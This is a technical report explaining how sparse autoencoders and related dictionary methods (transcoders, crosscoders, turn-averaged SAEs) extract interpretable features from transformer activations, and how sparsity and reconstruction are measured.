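# Finding interpretable features in transformer activations without labels, and measuring their number, sparsity and quality

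## Activations, features and superposition

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output from its input. Engineers design the procedure that trains a language model, but they do not specify the concepts the model learns to use, so researchers have to find those concepts after training. One branch of the field does this without labels. Researchers run a large amount of text through a model, record the numbers it computes internally, and use an algorithm to split those numbers into parts that a person might understand. The best-known algorithm for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the numbers recorded from the first.

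Activations are easy to split into parts, but it is much harder to tell whether the model uses those parts in its computation, and whether one set of parts is better than another.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a list of numbers, which its layers revise one after another. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. An activation with *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space called activation space.

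A layer has two components. Attention moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. Both add their output to the existing activation and leave the old contents in place. With a normalisation step left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ like this:

h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

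h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The activation at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. This running sum is called the residual stream.

The MLP computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ maps the activation h to a longer list of numbers, σ acts on each number separately (a common choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero), and W₂ maps the result back to the original length. The longer list is also an activation, and each of its entries is a neuron.

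A direction in activation space is a fixed pattern of numbers, and the dot product of an activation with that pattern measures how far the activation points that way. A neuron is the special case where the pattern has a single nonzero entry. There is some reason to look at neurons first, because σ treats each of them separately, but this reason doesn't apply to the coordinates of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could multiply representations of this kind by an invertible matrix, build the inverse into the next set of weights, and have exactly the same model. There is therefore little reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to be meaningful on its own.

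### Why single neurons looked unreadable

In image models, a neuron can sometimes be interpreted by recording what makes it fire. Elhage and colleagues cite neurons in the vision network InceptionV1 that reliably detect curves. But the same network has a neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a worse case in a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons, where one neuron fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer who sees that neuron fire learns very little about the input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and call a unit that responds to one coherent concept monosemantic.

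Language models also have some neurons that respond mainly to one kind of input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts experiments on the open Pythia models that found single neurons for French text or program code. Switching off one French neuron raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, so the larger model relied little on its French neuron. By 2023 the usual view was that neurons are the wrong unit for analysing language models, but researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire contested this in 2026.

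### The superposition hypothesis

If neurons are the wrong unit, one candidate for the right one is a general direction. The superposition hypothesis is a claim about how many such directions there are: a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions, as overlapping directions, and gets away with it because few features are present at any one time. Bricken and colleagues write the decomposition as

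x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activation, b is a constant offset, dᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on this token. The sum has more directions than x has dimensions, and nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. When there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) observes, so some neurons must be polysemantic.

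At most *d* directions can be mutually perpendicular in *d* dimensions, so if there are more than *d* features, some of their directions must overlap, and those features interfere with each other's readings. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, reading the activation along the first direction returns 1 + cos 72°, about 1.31, instead of 1. If only the second feature is present, the same reading returns 0.31 instead of 0, a small error that a threshold could remove. If all five are present at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, and no readout of any kind can distinguish this case from one where no features are present.

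Superposition depends on both sparse features and a nonlinearity that can discard small errors. Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case exactly. Take two features that are each on independently with probability *p*, and store both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU readout takes the positive part of h as the first feature and the positive part of −h as the second. It is wrong only when both features are on, which happens with probability p². It recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when each feature is on 1% of the time. The best linear readout recovers half the variance, no matter how rare the features are.

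The tradeoff between the number of features and their overlap is much better in high-dimensional spaces than in a plane. The number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a very large number of features can fit with only slight overlap between any two.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces such an arrangement. Their toy network compressed a list of synthetic features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and was trained to reconstruct the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and the loss gave more weight to errors on more important features. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero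 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

Storing an extra feature lowers the loss, but its overlap with other features raises it. In the linear network, the increase always outweighs the reduction. With a ReLU, negative interference doesn't raise the loss when only one feature is present, and a negative bias can also remove small positive interference.

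This shows that superposition can arise in training, but the authors thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons are not enough to establish superposition. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features lie on perpendicular axes, each at 45° to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't overlap because their directions are perpendicular.

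Bricken and colleagues found that the training objective can also produce the same result. A model might have one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for either of two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition. This is their explanation for why they failed to get interpretable neurons by training models with sparse activations.

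Success at extracting interpretable features does not establish that a model uses superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) calls it unclear how much evidence this success provides, and Barez and colleagues note that the extraction methods can return interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. They still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It seems best to treat it as a working assumption that motivates the methods but that their output alone cannot confirm.

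### Searching without a list of concepts

A supervised probe is an older and simpler way to find a concept in an activation, using labelled examples. A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents "this text is in French" collects passages labelled French or not French, records the model's activations on them, and fits a weighted sum of the activation entries that predicts the label. The probe's accuracy on passages not used in the fitting gives a clear score.

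The main limit of probing is that somebody has to think of the concept first. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned to add numbers in modular arithmetic, where the count wraps around as on a clock. A person would probably do this with ordinary carrying. The model used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect, so probably nobody would have prepared labels for it beforehand. A probe may also find information that the model never uses, since Shi and colleagues report that many properties of the input are readable even from networks with random weights.

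In unsupervised discovery, an algorithm first splits the activations into directions, using no other data, and people or other models then try to interpret each direction. This approach can find concepts that nobody had listed in advance. There are no labels, however, to score the results against, as there are for a probe, and this causes most of the difficulty in measuring these methods.

### Features and latents

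This report distinguishes features from latents. A feature is something the model represents, whether or not anyone has found it. A latent is one unit of a learned dictionary, which is the full set of directions that a method returns. Researchers hope that latents match features.

Much of the literature, Bricken and colleagues included, uses "features" for both a model's features and a dictionary's latents. Sharkey and colleagues explain that many researchers moved to "latent" because "feature" had come to cover several different ideas. The distinction matters because the number of latents can change when the number of features doesn't. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons of the same model. The number of latents grew 256-fold across these dictionaries, while the number of features in the model, whatever it was, stayed the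 same.

"Feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because "cat plus car" then qualifies as much as "cat" or "car" does. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a model has discovered and people have not. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it was slightly circular. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it.

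That last wording allows for features that are not single directions. Shi and colleagues cite work that found days of the week and months arranged in circles, each in a two-dimensional slice of activation space, although researchers dispute what the circles mean. A dictionary of single directions has no entry for a circle, but it will still return latents for that part of the space, and they may look sensible. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features or features are only a convenient description after the fact.

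### From images to language models

The mathematics comes from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked why cells in the visual cortex respond to small, tilted edges. They used sparse coding, which treats an image as a weighted sum of basic patterns and looks for patterns that rebuild natural images accurately with few of the weights far from zero. Their algorithm learned 192 patterns from 16-by-16-pixel patches of ten photographs of the American northwest. Most of the patterns were small, tilted and tuned to a particular scale, much like the responses of the cells. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the main directions of variation, had not produced such patterns.

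Before turning to photographs, Olshausen and Field tested their sparse coding algorithm on artificial images built from components they had chosen, and it recovered those components. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focused on codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, which is the situation superposition would create inside a network.

*Toy Models of Superposition* appeared in 2022. Later that year, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* proposed a form of sparse coding for language models that takes little compute: an autoencoder with a penalty on how strongly its units fire. The team at Conjecture, an AI company, built artificial activations from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions. The autoencoder recovered the directions, which somewhat surprised the team.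 In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied the approach to their one-layer model, training the autoencoder on 8 billion activations.

### How many, how sparse, how good

With artificial data, researchers can compare the directions an autoencoder learns with the ones used to generate the data. Conjecture did this and found that dictionaries from one to eight times the true size recovered the features almost completely. The sparsity penalty had to fall within a range spanning slightly less than a factor of ten, and the right penalty increased with dictionary size. When the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder could reconstruct the data accurately but still learn the wrong directions.

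The team then moved to a small six-layer transformer, where they could no longer check any of this directly. They tried three substitutes: whether some units had stopped firing, whether the loss levelled off over a range of penalties, and whether dictionaries of different sizes agreed. The results looked different enough from the artificial case that the team wanted more experiments before drawing conclusions.

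Later measurements still don't establish how many features a model has or how sparse they are. Theory hardly limits the number, because activation space has room for so many nearly perpendicular directions. Every method imposes some level of sparsity, through a penalty or a fixed budget, and there is no ground truth for how many features are active on a real token.

The quality of a latent may be the hardest property to define, because "quality" covers several things. Bricken and colleagues wanted to be able to describe when a unit fires, to find that its effect on later computation fits that description, and to have the units together account for a significant part of what the layer does. They looked for a single metric that could serve the purpose test loss serves elsewhere in machine learning, but found none satisfactory. Human judgement cannot serve as ground truth either if people would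 not recognise some features.

For some trained models, researchers have a partial list of features to look for. A transformer trained on transcripts of chess games has to keep track of the board, and the position of every piece is on record, so researchers can check whether a dictionary has latents for these positions. But Shi and colleagues caution that people choose the list of properties, so it can include some that the model barely represents and omit others that it does represent.

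## How sparse autoencoders extract features

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a language model's activations through a hidden layer that has many more units than each activation vector has entries, with only a few units active at a time. Researchers train it to obtain the dictionary of directions it learns for this reconstruction. The language model stays unchanged.

### The basic method

Researchers first choose one place in a model to record activations, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) chose the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, because they wanted a layer that had many features but was not yet specialised for predicting the next token. They centred each activation, scaled it to length 1, and trained their largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens.

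The encoder turns an activation x into one number per latent:

f(x) = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here b is a constant offset and c holds one bias per latent. Each latent has its own row in the matrix E, and its strength depends on the dot product of that row with the activation. The decoder then adds up the dictionary's directions in these proportions:

x̂ = b + D f(x)

Column *i* of D is the direction dᵢ, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions, as in the superposition hypothesis. Each latent has an encoder row that determines when it fires and a decoder column that determines what it adds to the reconstruction.

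Training adjusts E, D, b and c by gradient descent to lower the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' strengths multiplied by a constant λ. Researchers would rather penalise L0, the number of active latents, but a count changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. They use the sum of strengths instead because it changes smoothly enough to provide one.

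The autoencoder can lower this substitute penalty just by rescaling. If it halves every strength and doubles the length of every direction, the penalty falls by half and the reconstruction stays the same. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each decoder column at 1. A later version of the penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, so rescaling doesn't change it.

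### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a plane contains three features, whose directions have length 1 and lie 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Suppose the decoder's columns and the encoder's rows both equal these directions, and the biases are zero. The dot product of any two different directions is −½.

If only the first feature is active, with value 2, the activation is (2, 0). The encoder's dot products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the decoder returns 2d₁, the original activation.

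If the first two features are both active at size 1, the activation is d₁ + d₂. Its dot product with each of these directions is 1 − ½ = ½. Its dot product with the third direction is −1, which ReLU sets to zero. The right latents fire, but each has half the correct value because the two features interfere with each other.

Better encoder rows would not solve this. The three directions sum to zero, so any row whose dot product with d₁ is 1 must have dot products with d₂ and d₃ that add up to −1. It can avoid interference from one of them but not from both. Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 rebuild the activation exactly, and a search over possible strengths for this activation would find them. Classical sparse coding runs such a search for every input. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single pass through the encoder, which takes much less computation but is less exact. *Sparse Autoencoders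 for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats this gap as a separate limit that neither more training data nor a better sparsity rule necessarily removes.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty causes a different error, which would occur even if no directions overlapped. Take a latent whose correct strength is *a*, and let *z* be the strength that the autoencoder assigns. With a direction of length 1, the loss is

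(a − z)² + λz

For z ≥ 0, the loss (a − z)² + λz has derivative −2(a − z) + λ with respect to *z*, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. With a = 2 and λ = 0.4, the best value is 1.8. The correct value of 2 would give a loss of 0.8, all from the penalty, while 1.8 gives 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76. With the same λ, the best value is zero if *a* is below 0.2.

The penalty removes weak readings, as intended, but it also subtracts 0.2 from every strong one, an effect called shrinkage. Scaling the strengths back up after training doesn't fully fix this, because the penalty can also leave the encoder and decoder with worse directions.

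A penalty on the number of active latents would instead remove weak readings and leave strong ones at full size. If using the latent added a flat 0.4 to the loss, the best choice would be z = a when a² exceeds 0.4, and zero otherwise. Several newer designs are meant to produce this behaviour while still being trainable by gradient descent.

### Changing the sparsity rule

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, observed that the encoder has two jobs. It decides which latents are active, where the penalty is useful, and it estimates how strong they are, where the penalty only adds bias. Their Gated SAE separates the two:

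g(x) = G(x − b) + c₁

f(x) = 1[g(x) > 0] ⊙ ReLU(M(x − b) + c₂)

The first factor is 1 for latents whose gate is open and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The penalty applies only to the positive part of g(x), so it doesn't directly shrink the strengths. But a gate that is either 0 or 1 passes no gradient back to G. The loss therefore has a third term, which measures how well a frozen copy of the decoder can reconstruct the activation from the positive part of g(x). This term trains the gates to detect latents that help with reconstruction, and freezing the copy keeps the term from altering the dictionary.

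The rows of G and M have the same directions and differ only in scale, so the design adds only two parameters per latent. The additional loss term increases the compute for each training update by about 50%. In tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs largely removed shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty altogether. Their TopK SAE computes all the encoder's outputs, keeps the *k* largest for each token, and sets the others to zero:

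f(x) = TopK(E(x − b))

The main loss is then just the reconstruction error. With no L1 penalty there is no pressure towards smaller strengths, and researchers can choose L0 directly instead of trying different values of λ until the average comes out right. (The idea of a *k*-sparse autoencoder is from 2013, well before its use on language models.)

Even with TopK, many latents in a large dictionary stop firing during training. A latent that never fires gets no gradient from the main loss, so it can't recover. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90% were dead without countermeasures. To reduce this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to the direction it adds. They also added an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents with the largest encoder outputs,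 usually 512 of them, to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With both changes, 7% of the latents in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million, were dead.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) kept a penalty but changed both the activation function and the quantity being penalised. Because of interference, an encoder output can be slightly positive when its feature is absent, and ReLU lets this false reading through. Lowering the bias removes it but also lowers every true reading. For example, lowering the bias by 0.5 turns a false reading of 0.3 into 0, but it also turns a true reading of 2 into 1.5. The JumpReLU function sets everything below a threshold θ to zero and leaves everything above it unchanged, so with θ = 0.5 the same readings become 0 and 2. Each latent learns its own threshold.

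The loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀, where ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active latents. On any one token, a tiny change in the threshold θ almost never changes the loss, so the gradient is zero. But the average loss over all tokens changes smoothly with θ, because a few readings cross the threshold. The team estimated the slope of this average from tokens whose readings fell in a narrow window around θ, and gave the optimiser that estimate instead of zero. This technique is called a straight-through estimator.

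A Gated SAE with shared row directions is mathematically a JumpReLU encoder, so the two differ in how they are trained. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs at equal sparsity, and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs. JumpReLU also avoids the sorting step that TopK needs.

TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, however much information the activation contains, and JumpReLU requires a search over λ to reach a desired L0. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep the *n* × *k* largest values across a batch of *n* tokens. Suppose *k* is 2 and the batch has two tokens, one with encoder outputs of 5, 4, 3 and 0.2 and the other with 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps two values for each token, while BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 for the first and only the value 1 for the second.

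After training, BatchTopK switches to one fixed threshold so that a latent's activity does not depend on the other tokens in the batch. The threshold is estimated by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of many batches. In one dictionary, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models tested. On Gemma 2 2B, it also reconstructed them better than JumpReLU, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at the sparsest setting.

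Researchers mostly compare these four designs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, which doesn't show that each design comes closer than the last to the model's true features. Researchers can also set *k* directly but may not know the right value. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a synthetic experiment, with 128 known features and a varying number active, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features at *k* = 20 but only 23.4% at *k* = 50.

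### Nested dictionaries

Optimizing for sparsity can distort the features a dictionary learns, even with a perfect sparsity rule. Suppose a general feature, "female name", has direction p, and a more specific one, "the name Lily", has a perpendicular direction q. Every Lily token has both features, so its activation is p + q. A dictionary with separate latents for p and q needs two active latents on that token. A dictionary with a latent along p + q needs only that latent, so the general latent can be inactive on Lily tokens. The general latent then represents "female names except Lily". This problem is called absorption, and Matryoshka SAEs are an attempt to reduce it.

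Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and required the first few to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group, and so on up to the full dictionary. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, the loss is

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

plus the auxiliary term for dead latents. Their main dictionary had 65,536 latents, with smaller ones nested inside it at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720.

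In the Lily example, suppose the smallest group contains only the general latent. The group's squared error is ‖p + q‖² = 2 if that latent doesn't fire and 1 if it fires at strength 1. Firing now lowers the loss and leaves only q for the later latent to add.

The Matryoshka SAE still used BatchTopK to enforce sparsity. With an average of 40 active latents on Gemma 2 2B, its absorption rate on a first-letter test was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Explained variance fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. That seems worthwhile if the aim is interpretation. Ordering the latents doesn't make the dictionary unique, though. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nothing in the loss guarantees the same useful latents from one training run to the next.

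### Transcoders

An SAE trained on the output of an MLP finds directions in that output, but it doesn't describe how the MLP produced them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, kept the usual architecture and changed the target. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output:

T(x) = D ReLU(Ex + c) + b

L = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

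It is in effect a wider and sparser replacement for the MLP. This makes connections between layers much easier to calculate. If latent *i* belongs to an earlier transcoder and latent *j* to a later one, the direct contribution of *i* to *j* on the same token is

fᵢ(x) (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where eⱼ is the encoder row of latent *j*. Only the first factor depends on the text. The second comes from the weights alone and holds for every input. With ordinary SAEs on either side of an MLP, the path between two latents runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection has to be worked out afresh for each input.

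A latent's encoder weights can give a clue to its meaning before anyone looks at examples. Researchers multiplied the encoder row of one latent in GPT-2 small by the vectors for every token in the vocabulary. The highest scores went to fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggested that the latent responds to Polish surnames. In a blind comparison on another model, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an SAE, a difference too small to favor either method with samples of this size.

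Transcoders sometimes have a larger reconstruction error than SAEs. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path, Wx, from input to output, so the sparse latents don't have to model the linear part of the MLP's behaviour. W starts at zero and is trained with the other parameters. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that this path fixes the reconstruction problem. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers stop training SAEs on MLP outputs and train skip transcoders instead. The one disadvantage it mentions is that a transcoder needs a particular component to imitate, while an SAE can work directly on the residual stream.

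More recently, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared SAEs with transcoders on a transformer whose MLP output is, by construction, a combination of a few vectors from a fixed list. The transcoder did better on every metric, at each sparsity level and with each sparsity rule tested, even though an SAE of the right size could have learned exactly this list. The SAE also had the seemingly easier task, since it receives the output it has to reconstruct, while the transcoder has to predict that output from the MLP's input. A plausible reason for the transcoder's advantage is that many dictionaries can reconstruct an output about equally well, and the input helps narrow them down. The size of the advantage could be different in an ordinary transformer, which isn't designed to be sparse.

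### Crosscoders

The residual stream carries much of its content forward from layer to layer, so separate SAEs on neighbouring layers often learn the same thing several times. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained one dictionary on all the layers at once. Writing aˡ for the activation at layer *l*, a crosscoder computes

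f(x) = ReLU(Σₗ Eˡaˡ + c)

âˡ = Dˡf(x) + bˡ

Each latent has a single strength across all layers but a separate decoder direction for each layer. The loss sums the reconstruction errors over the layers and penalises each latent's strength in proportion to the summed lengths of its decoder directions. One latent can therefore represent a feature whose direction changes between layers, provided the feature is active on the same tokens in each layer.

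On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. At large compute budgets, however, it needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Many of its latents had decoder vectors of substantial length in most layers, which looked like evidence of features that span the model.

*fmxcoders* (2026) casts doubt on that evidence. In its tests on four language models, the decoder lengths of standard crosscoders were spread across layers, but only one or two layers on average effectively drove each latent's activity. The architecture permits cross-layer features, but that is evidently not enough for the crosscoder to find them. The paper's alternative builds every latent's weights from a small set of patterns shared between layers, and randomly hides layers during training so that no latent can depend on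 just one. This cut the reconstruction error by 25–50% and gave 3 to 13 times as many latents that a language model judged coherent.

Crosscoders can also compare two models instead of the layers of one model. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with a million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Most latents had decoder vectors of similar length for both models, but each model also had between four and five thousand latents that were almost exclusive to it. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies the method to snapshots of one model taken during training to track when its features appear.

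The interesting latents in such a comparison are those exclusive to one model, but most of those in the Claude experiment were hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive latents tend to be more polysemantic and to fire more often. The L1 penalty may also make shared latents look exclusive. It penalizes the length of a latent's decoder direction in each model separately, so if a concept matters only slightly in the base model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero and make the concept look new in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) replaces the penalty with a BatchTopK rule, which selects latents by their activation multiplied by the sum of the lengths of their two decoder directions.

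### Latents for longer stretches of text

All these designs process one token's activation at a time, so a conversation of a few thousand tokens yields hundreds of thousands of active latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls many of them "boring" because they track syntax or particular words. Two teams responded in 2026 by averaging activations over longer passages before looking for latents.

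*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) trains an ordinary BatchTopK SAE to reconstruct the mean activation over a whole conversation turn, x̄ = (1/|T|) Σₜ xₜ. The mean has the same number of entries as a single activation, so the code needs no changes. Details that vary from token to token largely cancel in the average, while a topic or tone that runs through the turn remains. The paper uses activations from the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and an SAE with 32,768 latents, of which an average of 128 are active per turn.

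In one example, the model had answered that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The latents from a per-token SAE were related to digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged SAE had a latent automatically described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The examples were hand-picked, and this one can't show whether the latent tracks wrong answers or only a type of puzzle that the model usually gets wrong.

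In systematic tests, per-token latents were better for identifying a turn, but turn-averaged latents were judged to cover its content more completely. In the first test, a language model had to pick the right turn from ten candidates using only the descriptions of its active latents. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with per-token latents, ranked by their highest activation in the turn, and 73.9% with turn-averaged ones. In the second, a judge saw a 24-field summary of the turn and chose which of two lists of latents covered it more completely. Turn-averaged latents won 79.7% of comparisons with the same per-token list, and an average of 87.9% against all four alternatives. The 79.7% figure is more informative because two of the alternatives were weak.

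Even that figure depends on the judge. In a separate check, the average win rate fell to 49.1%, no better than chance, when the opening of the judge's answer was supplied, a common way to control its format. Three other set-ups favoured turn-averaged latents by varying margins. A comparison that used text embeddings instead of a judge also ranked them first, but only narrowly, with a score of 0.663 against 0.647 for the better of the two per-token lists.

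The team also tried to get both kinds of latent from one dictionary. In their nested SAE, all the latents together reconstruct individual tokens, and half of them must also reconstruct the turn's average. It reconstructed tokens almost as well as a per-token SAE (normalised error of 0.167 against 0.162), but did worse than both simpler designs in judged comparisons of coverage.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, asked whether the gain comes from averaging or from what the autoencoder has to predict. They cut documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained three kinds of SAE on the chunks' average activations:

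- Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average of the chunk it receives.
- Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which the language model has processed separately.
- Joint-Chunk reconstructs its own chunk with the full dictionary and predicts the neighbour with the first half.

All the SAEs, including two token-level ones trained for comparison, used BatchTopK, had 65,536 latents and were trained on a billion tokens of text. One of the two token-level SAEs was a Temporal SAE, which has an extra loss term that encourages some latents to activate similarly on adjacent tokens.

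In a sample of 1,000 latents from each dictionary, 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk latents and 17.2% of the token-level BatchTopK SAE latents responded to a stable meaning that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. By this count, averaging alone doubled the share of high-level latents, although about two-thirds of the Mean-Chunk latents still did not meet the criterion.

Cross-Chunk was best at matching a passage to another from the same document when the two shared few words. It ranked the right passage among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. This result is less surprising given that Cross-Chunk's training task was very close to predicting a neighbour from the same document.

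A test on backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan for another, gives stronger evidence. Researchers looked for latents that detect backtracking, then rewrote the passages to remove giveaway words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk still detected backtracking in 66% of the rewritten passages, while both token-level SAEs detected it in under 5%. The Temporal SAE had the highest detection rate on the original passages, which covered several kinds of reasoning, so token-level latents seem to have relied on the giveaway words. However, averaging gives a latent one strength for all the tokens in a chunk, so it can indicate that a passage contains backtracking but not where the plan changes.

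## Measuring sparsity and reconstruction

Every sparse autoencoder balances having few active latents against reconstructing its input accurately. Researchers can measure both sparsity and reconstruction accuracy without labels, so nearly every paper that proposes a new design reports them. Neither measures interpretability, and each can improve without the latents getting better.

### Counting active latents

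L0 is the number of latents with nonzero strength, averaged over tokens:

L0 = E[‖f(x)‖₀]

An L0 of 64 could mean that every token has 64 active latents, or that half the tokens have 4 and the other half have 124. L0 also counts a latent firing at strength 0.01 the same as one firing at 10. In their paper on Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that this makes L0 sensitive to noise, because standard SAEs tend to have a fair number of latents that fire very weakly.

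The L1 norm adds up the strengths instead, E[Σᵢ fᵢ(x)], so it can't distinguish a few strong latents from many weak ones. One latent at strength 4 and forty latents at strength 0.1 both give an L1 of 4, although the first code is far easier to read. Since L1 also changes when the autoencoder rescales its strengths, most researchers use it only as a training penalty and report L0. An exception is *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which uses the average L1 norm to measure a representation and looks for the lowest value that keeps the reconstruction error under a limit.

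The firing density of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active. The densities of all *n* latents add up to L0, so the mean density is L0/n. The mean is a poor guide to a typical latent because densities range over several orders of magnitude. Researchers therefore plot a histogram of them, usually on a logarithmic scale. Dead latents are at the far left, and latents that fire on a large share of tokens are at the far right. The histogram can't show whether a latent means anything. A latent that fires on one token in a million might respond to a rare concept or to nothing coherent.

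### Measuring the reconstruction

Explained variance compares the squared error with the error from always predicting the mean activation x̄:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and the mean alone scores 0%. Some papers report the fraction itself, under the name normalised mean squared error.

Explained variance gives the most credit for reconstructing the directions along which activations vary most, which need not be the directions that most affect the model's predictions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes a part of the residual stream that accounts for much of its length but has little direct effect on the next-token prediction. Reconstructing that part still raises an SAE's explained variance. Errors of the same size can also change the model's predictions by different amounts. Gao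 and colleagues found that, in GPT-2 small with L0 fixed at 128, TopK SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than other designs with the same squared error.

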